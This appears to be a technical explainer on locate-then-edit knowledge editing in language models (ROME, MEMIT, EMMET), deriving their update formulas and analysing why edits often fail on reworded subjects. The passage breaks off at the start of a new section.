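# Why locate-then-edit updates fail outside the prompts used to compute them

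## What does a locate-then-edit update compute, and from which prompts?

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a trained language model without retraining it. Developers want this because facts go out of date, models get facts wrong, and retraining is very expensive for a single correction. Locate-then-edit methods, one family of editing techniques, pick out a few layers that seem to hold the fact and change only the weights of those layers, using a closed-form formula. The two best-known are ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, and *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) then introduced MEMIT to change thousands of facts at once.

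In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Slovenia, continent, Europe), and an edit replaces the object. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit that moves Slovenia from Europe to Antarctica. The new answer is absurd, so if the model outputs "Antarctica", that answer comes from the edit. After the edit, the prompt "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" produces the new answer, but the edit often fails if the prompt uses "Republic of Slovenia" instead or comes after a long unrelated passage.

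Yan and colleagues used ROME to edit Llama-2-7B one fact at a time. They used 400 test facts from CounterFact, the benchmark that came with ROME, and kept only facts that the model had answered correctly before the edit. They counted an edit as successful only when the new answer became the model's top prediction. ROME succeeded 100% of the time on the edit prompt itself and 63.8% of the time on paraphrases. The success rate was 61.0% when the subject was reworded (GPT-4o mini supplied ten alternatives for each), 89.8% when 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text preceded the prompt, and 13.0% when the tokens of the subject's name were shuffled.

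Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a shuffled name no longer means the same thing, so a model that fails to answer "Antarctica" for a scrambled "Slovenia" has arguably done nothing wrong. The shuffled-name test is useful for studying how the edit works, but failing it is not a fair criticism of the edit. Failures on reworded subjects are a fairer criticism, although some of the rewordings may be names that Llama-2 never strongly associated with the subject. The pattern holds on two other open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, where ROME reached 71.1% and 63.2% with reworded subjects.

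### Tokens, layers and the two matrices of an MLP

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-2, for instance, reads "Slovenia" as "Sloven" followed by "ia". The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which Meng and colleagues did most of the work on ROME. A layer does not overwrite what it receives. It adds to it:

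$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the residual stream, the running sum at token $i$ after layer $l$. The layer's attention produces $a_i^l$, and its feed-forward network, or MLP, produces $m_i^l$. To predict the next word, the model decodes the vector at the last token of the prompt after the last layer.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. So the vector at the final token of "Slovenia" can depend only on the name and the text before it. Rewording what follows, such as "belongs to the continent of", doesn't change that vector.

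The MLP works on one token at a time, with two matrices. The first widens the vector (from 1,600 numbers to 6,400 in GPT-2 XL), a simple nonlinear function acts on the result, and the second matrix brings it back to the original width:

$$k = \sigma\big(W_{in}\,\gamma(h)\big), \qquad m = W k$$

The function $\gamma$ only normalises the input, which is the residual stream as it reaches the MLP. Locate-then-edit methods change $W$, the second matrix. They call its input $k$ the key and its output $m$ the value. (Attention has its own "keys" and "values", which are something else.)

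The names "key" and "value" come from the idea that a single matrix can work as a memory, which Kohonen and Anderson each described in 1972. The stored keys are the columns of a matrix $K$, the matching values are the columns of $V$, and $W$ is chosen so that $WK \approx V$ with the smallest squared error. Multiplying $W$ by a stored key then gives roughly the right value. Unlike a database with exact lookup, the matrix returns an output for any input, and Yan and colleagues show that this output is a weighted sum of the stored values. On this view, the key for Slovenia produces a value that contains the model's information about Slovenia, and an editor who wants the model to place Slovenia on a different continent has to make the same key produce a different value.

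The derivation of ROME uses the idealisation that pre-training made $W$ the least-squares optimum for some set of keys and values that nobody can inspect.

### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave the usual three-step account of recall in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each of two models, GPT-2 XL and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, they took about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model answered correctly and disabled parts of the computation to see which ones the correct answers depended on.

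In the first step, early MLPs add information about the subject to the vector at the last subject token. Geva and colleagues decoded that vector at each layer as if it were the model's final output, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and measured the share that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens include Marvel, Ultron and Stark. The share rises through the layers to nearly half. Zeroing the outputs of ten early MLP layers at that token reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. This happens at the last subject token because it is the only token in the name with access to the whole name.

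Next, information about the relation reaches the final token of the prompt. When Geva and colleagues stopped the final token from attending to the words outside the subject in a window of neighbouring layers, the probability of the right answer dropped by 35 to 45%. These layers were earlier than the ones where attention to the subject mattered.

Then attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, extract the answer. Blocking the final token from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. For 68.2% of the prompts, the correct answer was the top-scoring word in at least one attention layer's update to the final token. In the subject's vector, that answer ranked about thousandth on average. The heads therefore select one attribute from many, and which one they select depends on the relation.

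The account describes the typical case, but in about a third of the prompts the answer was not the top prediction at any attention layer. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that decoding a middle layer as though it were the last only approximates what the vector holds. They also found that for 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, the subject's tokens were already linked to the answer by some attention head's own weights, which ROME does not edit.

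### Where ROME writes

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit. They added noise to the subject's tokens in 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL could answer, then restored one internal vector at a time and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability came back. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last subject token recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs from several consecutive layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They inferred that the edit should target the middle MLP layers, though later work disputes this inference.

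As a check, they tried edits at every combination of layer and token. Edits at the last subject token, around layer 18, carried over best to paraphrases, and ROME uses that layer in GPT-2 XL. Yan and colleagues worked at layer 5 of Llama-2.

ROME changes the first of the three steps by putting a new attribute into the enriched subject representation. The edit works only if the other two steps run as before, so that later attention heads extract the new attribute.

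### The three computations in ROME

**The key.** ROME needs a vector that stands for the subject. The vector entering $W$ at the last subject token varies with whatever text comes first, so ROME averages over several openings:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject's name, $x_j$ is one of the short prefixes, and $k(\cdot)$ is the key at the last token of the name. The model itself generates the prefixes. The main text of the ROME paper describes 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, but the appendix describes 20, ten with 5 tokens and ten with 10.

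The averaging made only a small difference on CounterFact. Meng and colleagues report an overall score of 89.2 with the standard prefixes and 86.1 with none. This score combines results on edit prompts, paraphrases and prompts about neighbouring subjects. Ten additional prefixes of length 50 raised it to 89.3, and sixty short ones left it at 89.2. Because CounterFact keeps the subject's name fixed in all its test prompts, the experiment could not show whether the key stays stable when the name changes.

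Because $k_*$ is an average, it is also not quite the key of any actual prompt, including the edit prompt.

**The target value.** The second computation looks for an output vector that would make the model give the new answer. No weights change yet. ROME runs the edit prompt, replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$, looks at what the model predicts, and improves $z$ by gradient descent. The quantity to minimise is

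$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{z}\big[o_* \mid x_j + p\big] \;+\; \lambda\, D_{KL}\Big(P_{z}[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\,\Big\|\,P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\Big)$$

where $p$ is the edit prompt, $o_*$ is the new answer, and $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place. The first term is small when the new answer is likely after every prefixed copy of the edit prompt. The second is a penalty on side effects. Its prompt $p'$ has the form "{subject} is a", and the KL divergence measures how far the predictions for that prompt have moved from the original model's. For Slovenia, it discourages a vector that gets "Antarctica" out of the model by making it forget that Slovenia is a country.

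The search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early once the loss falls to 0.05. If the penalty were zero at that point, the new answer would have a probability of about 95% on the prefixed prompts. The relation appears in only one wording throughout, so nothing in the objective rewards a $z$ that would also work for "The continent on which Slovenia lies is".

**The update.** ROME now has a key $k_*$ and a target value $v_*$, and must change $W$ so that one produces the other with as little disturbance as possible to what $W$ already stores. That is a least-squares problem with a constraint:

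$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The solution takes only a few lines. If the old matrix was optimal for the old pairs, it satisfies $WKK^T = VK^T$. With the constraint added through a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$, the new matrix satisfies $\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$. Subtract the first equation from the second and the unknown $V$ disappears. Writing $C$ for $KK^T$, what remains is $(\hat{W}-W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$, and therefore

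$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

Substituting the first formula into the constraint gives the second. The numerator is the difference between ROME's target value and the value $W$ currently returns.

The change to $W$ is rank-one, meaning it is a single column times a single row. For every key, the edit therefore adds a multiple of the same vector $\Lambda$ to the output, and only the multiple depends on the key. For $k_*$, the multiple is exactly the amount needed to reach the target output, but the constraint applies only to $k_*$ and guarantees no particular output for other keys.

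$C$ is the key covariance matrix, and it protects unrelated facts. The true $K$ is unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys collected by running the model over Wikipedia articles, using ordinary tokens of every kind and not just names. Suppose, for example, that keys had two coordinates, that the first was typically about twice as large as the second on ordinary text, and that $C$ had 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For $k_* = (1, 1)$, the row $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(\tfrac14, 1)$. The edit then responds mostly to the second coordinate, which is seldom large on ordinary text, so it usually has little effect there.

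The whole procedure takes about two seconds for GPT-2 XL on one graphics card.

### What MEMIT changes

MEMIT starts from the same idea but has to fit many facts into the same matrices. It also spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J).

It begins at the last of those layers, $L$. For each fact it searches for a change $\delta$ to the residual stream at the last subject token, so that $z = h^L + \delta$ makes the new answer likely:

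$$z = h^L + \arg\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} -\log P_{h^L + \delta}\big[o_* \mid x_j + p\big]$$

The prompts are again prefixed copies of a single edit prompt. ROME optimises the output of one MLP, whereas MEMIT optimises the whole hidden state at layer $L$ and then updates the MLPs at and below that layer so that together they produce it.

For each matrix, MEMIT drops the hard constraint. It adds up the squared errors on the old pairs and on the new ones and minimises the total. With the new keys as columns of $K_1$ and the values it wants as columns of $M_1$, the change is

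$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0K_1, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^T]$$

$W_0$ is the matrix before the edit, and $R$ collects the gaps. The number $\lambda$ (not the $\lambda$ in ROME's loss) sets how much weight the old memories get relative to the new ones, and Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical value. ROME has no such parameter, because multiplying $C$ by a constant doesn't change the result of its formula.

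The case of a single edit in a single layer makes the difference plain. With one key $k$ and one gap $r$, a standard matrix identity turns MEMIT's formula into

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,k^T C_0^{-1}}{1 + k^T C_0^{-1}k}$$

This is ROME's update with an extra 1 in the denominator. Let $q = k^TC_0^{-1}k$. The update makes a fraction $q/(1+q)$ of the intended change at the edit key, which is half when $q$ is 1, four fifths when $q$ is 4, and always below 1. A larger $\lambda$ protects old facts better but makes $q$ smaller, so less of the intended change is made.

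To share the work between layers, MEMIT goes upwards from the lowest and gives each layer $l$ the portion

$$r^l = \frac{z - h^L}{L - l + 1}$$

of the gap that still remains at layer $L$. With six layers, the first takes a sixth of the gap, the second a fifth of what is left, and so on, which would come to equal shares if every layer delivered in full. Since a change in one layer alters the inputs of all the layers above it, MEMIT runs the model again after each step and recomputes the keys, each of them averaged over prefixes as in ROME.

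Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, argue that ROME and MEMIT are versions of the same method. Both preserve old outputs and memorise new ones, but ROME imposes the new outputs as an equality constraint, while MEMIT minimises a squared error. Spreading the edit over several layers is a separate step that could be added to either. When they restricted MEMIT to one layer and made single edits, its paraphrase scores were within a quarter of a point of ROME's on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but five points lower on Llama-2. They also derived EMMET, a version of ROME that edits many facts at once and reduces to ROME's formula when there is only one.

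Yan and colleagues tested four of these methods on Llama-2-7B. R-ROME in the table is a more stable implementation of ROME.

| Method | Edit prompt | Paraphrase | Reworded subject | Shuffled subject | After long text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0 | 63.8 | 61.0 | 13.0 | 89.8 |
| R-ROME | 99.7 | 62.1 | 58.9 | 14.7 | 89.5 |
| EMMET | 99.7 | 63.0 | 59.7 | 16.3 | 83.7 |
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 71.9 | 73.3 | 30.0 | 92.3 |

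The first three methods fail at nearly the same rates, as expected if they compute nearly the same thing. MEMIT does noticeably better. Its softer constraint is probably not the reason, because Gupta and colleagues found that single-layer MEMIT did somewhat worse than ROME on paraphrases in this same model. Spreading the update over several layers is a more likely reason, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. The ranking may also not hold in other settings, since Meng and colleagues found that ROME held up better under rephrasing than MEMIT in GPT-J with few edits.

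### Why the first evaluations looked so much better

The results in that table are worse than the 2022 papers would suggest. Meng and colleagues reported a paraphrase score of 96.4% for ROME on GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues got 96.7% with R-ROME on Llama-2-7B, while Yan and colleagues got 62.1% on the same model.

Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. CounterFact's original paraphrase score counts a success whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one. If, after an edit, the new answer "Antarctica" has a probability of 5%, the old answer "Europe" has 2%, and some third word has 40%, this still counts as a success. Yan and colleagues count it as a failure, as would anyone using the model.

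The older papers contain a hint of this. Alongside the success rate they report the average margin, meaning the new answer's probability minus the old one's. In the Llama-2 experiment of Gupta and colleagues the margin was 99.9 points on edit prompts and 68.7 on paraphrases, while the success rate only slipped from 100% to 96.7%. For ROME on GPT-2 XL the margin fell from 97.9 to 62.7. So the edits were already arriving much weakened, and the headline number was too coarse to register it. (The two Llama-2 studies may also have used different paraphrases, so scoring need not explain the whole difference.)

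The other reason is how the benchmark prompts are written. CounterFact has 21,919 records, each with an edit prompt, two paraphrases, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects whose answers should stay the same. One record changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow, using the edit prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" and paraphrases such as "Gazi University is headquartered in". Meng and colleagues made the prompts by inserting the subject's name into hand-written templates for the relation. The name is therefore spelled identically in the edit prompt and every paraphrase, so a benchmark built this way cannot detect an edit that depends on the exact spelling.

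The other standard benchmark, zsRE, consists of questions with true answers, such as the year in which the Panzer 58 tank entered service. It scores the model's top prediction, and its paraphrases reword the question. MEMIT scored 89.7% on these paraphrases after 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J, so this strict criterion does not by itself produce low scores. But the rephrased question in the sample record still uses the name "Panzer 58". When Yan and colleagues reworded the subjects in zsRE, MEMIT succeeded on 53.7% of the prompts in Llama-2-7B and ROME on 44.4%.

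### What the editor fixes in advance

Before any weight changes, the editor has settled four things, and each explanation for the failures concerns at least one of them.

- The prefixes. In ROME's standard setting there are twenty, none longer than ten tokens, and the model wrote them. The key and the target value both average over them.
- The wording. The relation appears in one sentence and the subject under one name, with "{subject} is a" as the only other prompt. Even the direction is fixed: Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits.
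- The token position. The methods read the key at the last subject token and optimise the new value there, so a prompt has to contain the subject's name for the edit to work as designed.
- The layers. ROME changes one matrix and MEMIT a handful of neighbouring ones. All the attention weights stay as they were, including those of the heads that will later have to choose between "Europe" and "Antarctica".

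## How much of an edit reaches a prompt with a different key?

When a test prompt uses another name for the subject or puts different text before it, the edited matrix receives a different key $k$. ROME's constraint applies only to $k_*$, but the update formula still determines the matrix's exact output for $k$.

### The share of the edit delivered

ROME adds $\Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^T$ to $W$. Multiply the edited matrix by $k$, substitute the formula for $\Lambda$, and the result is

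$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \rho(k)\,\Delta v, \qquad \rho(k) = \frac{k^T C^{-1}k_*}{k_*^T C^{-1}k_*}, \qquad \Delta v = v_* - Wk_*$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the target value $v_*$ minus the original output of $W$ for the edit key $k_*$. The ratio $\rho(k)$ is the share of $\Delta v$ that the edit adds to the output for $k$. Its numerator is the whitened similarity between $k$ and $k_*$, and its denominator is the whitened similarity of $k_*$ to itself. For $k = k_*$, the share is 1 and the output is $v_*$. For a key with a share of 0.5, the new output is the old output plus half of $\Delta v$.

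This follows from the published formula by algebra alone, so it assumes nothing about how the model stores facts. It holds even if $C$ is a poor estimate, because the $C$ in the share is whatever matrix the editor used. Other researchers have derived the same ratio. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studies why a long series of edits damages facts that nobody meant to change, and finds that this ratio sets the size of the damage. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) calls it "trigger strength".

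Suppose that before the edit $W$ returned nearly the same output for "Republic of Slovenia" as for "Slovenia". After the edit, its output for the reworded name is roughly

$$(1-\rho)\,Wk_* + \rho\,v_*$$

When the share is 0.5, the later layers receive a vector halfway between the one that led to "Europe" and the one optimised to produce "Antarctica".

The share is also linear in $k$, so it isn't confined to the range from 0 to 1. A test key can receive more than the whole edit, or a negative amount that pushes the output away from the new answer. Because the share is linear and $k_*$ is an average over prefixed copies of the subject's name, the shares of those copies average exactly 1. Unless they are all equal, some copies get more than the full edit and others get less.

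Some failures cannot come from the key. "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" and "Slovenia lies on the continent of" differ only after the subject's name, so they have the same key at the name and receive the same share of the edit there. If an edit works on the first prompt and fails on the second, the cause must be in the value or the later layers.

### Two keys can look alike and receive very different shares

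The obvious way to compare two keys is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. It can be badly misleading here. Take keys with two coordinates and let

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = (1,\ 0.1)$$

On ordinary text, then, the first coordinate is typically about 1 in size and the second about 0.1. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ scales the second coordinate by 100, which gives $C^{-1}k_* = (1, 10)$ and $k_*^TC^{-1}k_* = 1 + 1 = 2$. The test key $(1, 0)$ has a cosine of 0.995 with the edit key, a whitened similarity of 1, and a share of 1/2. The table adds other test keys and shows what share of the edit they would receive if the editor replaced $C$ with the identity matrix.

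| Test key | Cosine with edit key | Share with $C$ | Share with identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | 0.995 | 1.50 | 1.01 |
| (1, 0.1) | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0) | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| (1, −0.05) | 0.989 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| (1, −0.1) | 0.980 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The second coordinate accounts for about 1% of the edit key's squared length but half of $k_*^TC^{-1}k_*$. A test key that almost perfectly matches the edit key in the first coordinate but is zero in the second therefore receives only about half of the edit.

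Hu and colleagues interpret this geometrically. Multiplying every key by $C^{-1/2}$, an operation known as whitening, rescales the space so that ordinary keys vary equally in all directions. The share is then the dot product of the rescaled edit and test keys, divided by the squared length of the rescaled edit key. In the example, the rescaled edit key is $(1, 1)$ and the test key stays at $(1, 0)$, so the angle between them grows from less than 6 degrees to 45 degrees.

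The share depends on the lengths of the keys as well as the angle between them, so it can change when the two keys swap roles. If the edit had been computed at $(1, 0)$ and tested at $(1, 0.1)$, the share would be 1 instead of 0.5. An edit computed at a longer name might therefore reach the shorter one in full while the reverse edit reaches it at only half strength, or the other way round. A single similarity score for the pair would not show this difference.

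It would be hasty to conclude from the table that $C$ is a mistake. With the identity matrix, the key $(1, -0.1)$ receives 98% of the edit. If that key belongs to Croatia, the edit has just moved Croatia to Antarctica as well, and $C$ is what prevents it. If it belongs to "Republic of Slovenia", $C$ is what makes the edit fail. Nothing in $C$ indicates which keys refer to the same thing. (*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) blames the inverse covariance for amplifying the changes that a new prompt causes in the key.)

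### The same share in MEMIT

When MEMIT makes one edit in one layer, a test key receives

$$\frac{q}{1+q}\;\rho(k)\; r$$

where $r$ is again the gap to be closed and $q$ the edit key's whitened similarity to itself. The fraction in front is the same for every prompt, including the edit prompt. Relative to what the edit prompt gets, then, a reworded subject does no better or worse than under ROME. Softening the constraint changes how loudly the edit is written and leaves the pattern of who hears it alone.

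Spreading the edit over several layers changes that pattern, because each layer has its own keys, its own $C$ and therefore its own share. A reworded name might be far from the original in one layer and close in the next. This could partly explain why MEMIT does better than ROME on reworded subjects, but that is a guess.

With several edits in one batch, a test key receives a mixture of all their value changes, each with its own coefficient. In EMMET, the batched version of ROME, the coefficients are

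$$\big(K_E^T C^{-1} K_E\big)^{-1} K_E^T C^{-1} k$$

with the edited keys as the columns of $K_E$. The matrix in brackets holds the whitened similarities of the edited keys to one another. Gupta and colleagues found that it was often close to impossible to invert accurately, and they added 0.1 to its diagonal to keep the calculation stable. Nearly parallel keys in the batch would produce this problem, since the formula must then deliver different value changes to keys that it can barely tell apart.

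### How large does the share have to be?

Yan and colleagues tried to answer this with a chain of short proofs. They begin with the weighted sum of stored values that a matrix memory returns. If $W$ really is the least-squares optimum for its stored keys and values, then $W = VK^TC^{-1}$, and for any key

$$Wk = \sum_i \big(k_i^T C^{-1} k\big)\, v_i$$

Each weight is the whitened similarity between a stored key and the current one. Yan and colleagues assume there are far more stored pairs than coordinates in a key, so $k$ can be written as a weighted sum of stored keys in infinitely many ways. This formula uses the sum with the smallest weights.

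Yan and colleagues conclude from this that an edit works as a patch, adding one more term to the sum and leaving the earlier terms unchanged. The old memories about Slovenia's continent still contribute, and the new value has to outweigh them. ROME's formula supports this for most keys, since $Wk$ appears in it unchanged. At the edit key, though, subtracting $Wk_*$ removes the old output completely. Yan and colleagues' version misses this because it adds a multiple of $v_*$, whereas ROME adds a multiple of $v_* - Wk_*$. At other keys, the old answer survives to the extent that the share falls short of 1.

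Next they ask how large the value change must be. The model scores each candidate word by multiplying the final vector with that word's output vector, and the highest score, or logit, wins. Call the output vectors of the old and new answers $w_{old}$ and $w_{new}$. Suppose the old answer leads by $\varepsilon_1$ before the edit, and the new one should lead by $\varepsilon_2$ afterwards. Suppose also that a single attention layer carries the edited output to the final token, with attention weight $a$ and value matrix $W_V$. The full edit then succeeds only if

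$$a\,(w_{new} - w_{old})^T W_V\, \Delta v > \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

An attention weight is never more than 1, so the inequality must also hold without $a$. A dot product is never more than the product of the two lengths, which gives a minimum size for the value change:

$$\|\Delta v\| > \frac{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2}{\|(w_{new}-w_{old})^TW_V\|}$$

The more firmly the model held the old answer, the larger the change has to be. Size alone is not enough, because $\Delta v$ must also point in a direction that $W_V$ turns into a preference for the new answer over the old one. (For a 90% probability against a single competitor, $\varepsilon_2$ must be $\ln 9$, or about 2.20. Yan and colleagues give 2.30, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

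A test prompt receives only the share $\rho$ of this, so the left side of the success condition shrinks by the same factor. The numbers in the following example are invented but realistic. When ROME's search for a target value stops early, at a probability of about 95%, the new answer leads a single competitor by about 3 logits. If "Europe" led "Antarctica" by 3 before the edit, the full edit moves the gap by 6. A share of 0.75 moves it by 4.5, which leaves "Antarctica" ahead by 1.5, with a probability of 82%. At a share of 0.5 the two answers tie, and at 0.25 the probability of "Antarctica" is only 18%.

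The share of the edit that must reach the test prompt for the new answer to tie with the old one grows with the old answer's original lead. If that lead was 1, a quarter of the edit is enough, but if it was 6, two thirds is required. On this arithmetic, edits to facts with larger original leads should carry over worse to reworded subjects, even when the keys move equally far.

### The two bounds

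An edit should hold for every prompt that means the same thing and leave all others alone. Yan and colleagues turn these demands into limits on the whitened similarity $\beta = k^TC^{-1}k_*$. For all equivalent keys it must be at least $\beta_{min}$, and for all unrelated keys its absolute value must be at most $\beta_{max}$, where

$$\beta_{min} = \frac{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2}{\|(w_{new}-w_{old})^T W_V\|\,\|v_*\|}, \qquad \beta_{max} = \frac{\varepsilon_3}{\max_w \|w - w_{new}\|\,\|W_V\|\,\|v_*\|}$$

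The margin $\varepsilon_3$ is the lead of an unrelated prompt's correct answer over the new answer. The maximum runs over the output vectors of the whole vocabulary.

These formulas use the raw whitened similarity and $v_*$, where ROME uses the share and $\Delta v$. The argument still holds with ROME's quantities substituted, but the correction matters when comparing the thresholds with measured similarities, because the raw numbers depend on the scale of $C$. Yan and colleagues also make a mistake in the specificity condition. They limit how much the edit helps the correct answer, when the danger is that it helps the new one. The sign doesn't matter in the final bound, which uses absolute values and lengths.

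They present both limits as requirements for a successful edit, but only $\beta_{min}$ is strictly necessary. A key whose similarity is below $\beta_{min}$ must fail, because even a perfectly aligned value would be too weak, and a key above it may still fail if the alignment is poor. Any unrelated key below $\beta_{max}$ is safe. An unrelated key above it is at risk of damage but may also be safe, because the bound assumes the worst possible direction.

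The length of the value appears in both denominators. Increasing it lowers $\beta_{min}$, so keys further away receive enough of the edit. But it also lowers $\beta_{max}$ by the same factor, so some unrelated prompts that used to be safe no longer are. Yan and colleagues describe this as a tension between robustness and specificity. The length cancels when one bound is divided by the other, so increasing it cannot change how much closer the equivalent keys must be than the unrelated ones.

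In the Slovenia example, suppose the full edit shifts the gap between "Europe" and "Antarctica" by 6 in favor of "Antarctica", and "Europe" initially leads by 3 for both "Republic of Slovenia" and Croatia. If 0.3 of the edit reaches the "Republic of Slovenia" prompt and 0.2 reaches the Croatia prompt, the gaps shift by 1.8 and 1.2, and both prompts still produce "Europe". Doubling the value change increases the shifts to 3.6 and 2.4. The "Republic of Slovenia" prompt then produces "Antarctica", while the Croatia prompt still produces "Europe", as it should.

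If Croatia's share is 0.35 instead, increasing the value doesn't help, because any value large enough to change the output for "Republic of Slovenia" will already have changed the output for Croatia. Whether a larger value can help therefore depends on whether the model's keys sort prompts by meaning, with every way of naming a subject closer to the edit key than any other subject is.

An edit would be perfectly specific if unrelated keys all had a share of exactly zero. To check for this, Hu and colleagues computed the share for every pair among 128 CounterFact subjects in eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-13B. In every layer, most pairs had a share close to zero, but a minority were far from it. The shares were clustered more tightly around zero in larger models. In the first layer of four models, the names of the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had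 a share above 0.95, and in GPT-J it was 1.00. An edit to that layer that changed one man's native language to French would also change the other's.

Hu and colleagues attribute such pairs to related meanings, noting that both men were native speakers of Russian. The perfect scores probably have a simpler explanation. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel in each layer, so its first MLP processes the last token of a name before attention has added any information from the earlier tokens. Two names that end in the same token therefore have exactly the same key in that layer. This would also explain another pair with a share of 1.00, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". ROME and MEMIT edit higher layers, where keys contain more of the name, so these cases are weak evidence about practical edits. The scattered high values in the other layers are a greater concern for such edits.

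Yan and colleagues also found that, with ROME on Llama-2-7B, the values were much longer after editing than before. They argue that the new value must be large enough to overturn the old answer at the edit key and to influence distant keys. The first reason is sound, but the second can't explain the large value, because ROME's search for $v_*$ doesn't use distant rewordings.

### What survives without the assumptions?

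Yan and colleagues simplify heavily to predict answers from the similarity between keys, and they acknowledge two of the simplifications.

Yan and colleagues treat the edited layer as though a single attention layer connected it to the output. In a real model, the edited vector first passes through more MLPs at the subject token, and attention heads in many layers then take it as input. They defend the direct path as the most immediate route, which is reasonable, but that doesn't make the other routes negligible. Later layers also normalise their inputs, so doubling a large value change will usually have less than double the effect. And since many heads contribute, their attention weights can add up to more than 1. An edit in a real model could therefore succeed below $\beta_{min}$.

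Some evidence suggests that the share of an edit reaching a prompt does not by itself determine whether the edit succeeds there. Yan and colleagues measured shares mostly below 0.4 for reworded subjects in Llama-2-7B, yet ROME succeeded on 61% of such prompts. Under the simple arithmetic above, this is possible only if the old answer usually led by less than 2. That may be true of many facts, or a partial edit may have a larger effect in the later layers than its size would suggest.

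Guo and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, though in a different kind of model, the diffusion language model LLaDA-8B. It fills in masked words anywhere in a text, and every token can attend to tokens before and after it. The subject's key therefore depends on how the prompt words the relation, so even a paraphrase with the same opening changes it. Across 1,000 edits, they measured the share of the edit that reached whichever token received the most. This share was about 0.61 on paraphrases, 0.08 on questions that asked for the fact in reverse, and 0.03 on a separate set of prompts about other subjects.

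They then computed the edit from a wider set of partly masked prompts, for both the forward and reverse directions. The share of the edit that reached paraphrases stayed between 0.61 and 0.62, but the new answer's lead over the old one more than doubled. The wider set changed the target value as well as the key, so the larger lead most likely came from a better value.

Treating an edit as one extra term assumes that the edit is lossless, meaning that it disturbs nothing already stored. Yan and colleagues say in a footnote that no real edit is lossless. The share already includes every disturbance, though, because it compares the matrix before the edit with the matrix after it. If $W$ was never a least-squares memory, we can't read $Wk$ as a sum of identifiable stored facts, but the edit still adds exactly $\rho(k)\Delta v$ to it.

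The assumption of a fixed attention weight is harder to drop. In the formula that Yan and colleagues use, the attention a token receives depends on the vector at that token, which the edit changes. They hold the weight fixed and reason that the subject must already receive the most attention, because causal tracing picked it out. But the edit might change how much attention the subject receives, which would also change the contributions of all the other tokens. The proof of the minimum size does not cover that case. The weight also depends on the final token of the prompt, so the subject can contribute different amounts to two prompts with equal shares.

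Without any of the three assumptions, the numerical thresholds no longer hold, and the only exact result left is for a share of zero. If every token in a prompt has a share of zero, the edited matrix gives the same outputs as before, so the model's answer cannot change, however many layers and attention heads follow. Because these layers respond continuously to their inputs, the edit must also fail when the shares are close enough to zero, provided the old answer had a clear lead. A share of 1 does not guarantee success, because the later layers receive the full value change but may still not turn it into the new answer.

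The argument about ordering holds in a weaker form if a larger share of the edit has a larger effect and a given share has a similar effect on the two prompts being compared. A similar effect is plausible for Slovenia and Croatia when both prompts ask for a continent. It is much less plausible when the unrelated prompt asks for Croatia's currency, because the later heads may then not use what the edit added about continents.

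## How far do subject keys move when the wording changes?

The share of an edit that ROME delivers averages exactly 1 over the twenty prefixed prompts used to compute its edit key, but the average over other prompts can be quite different.

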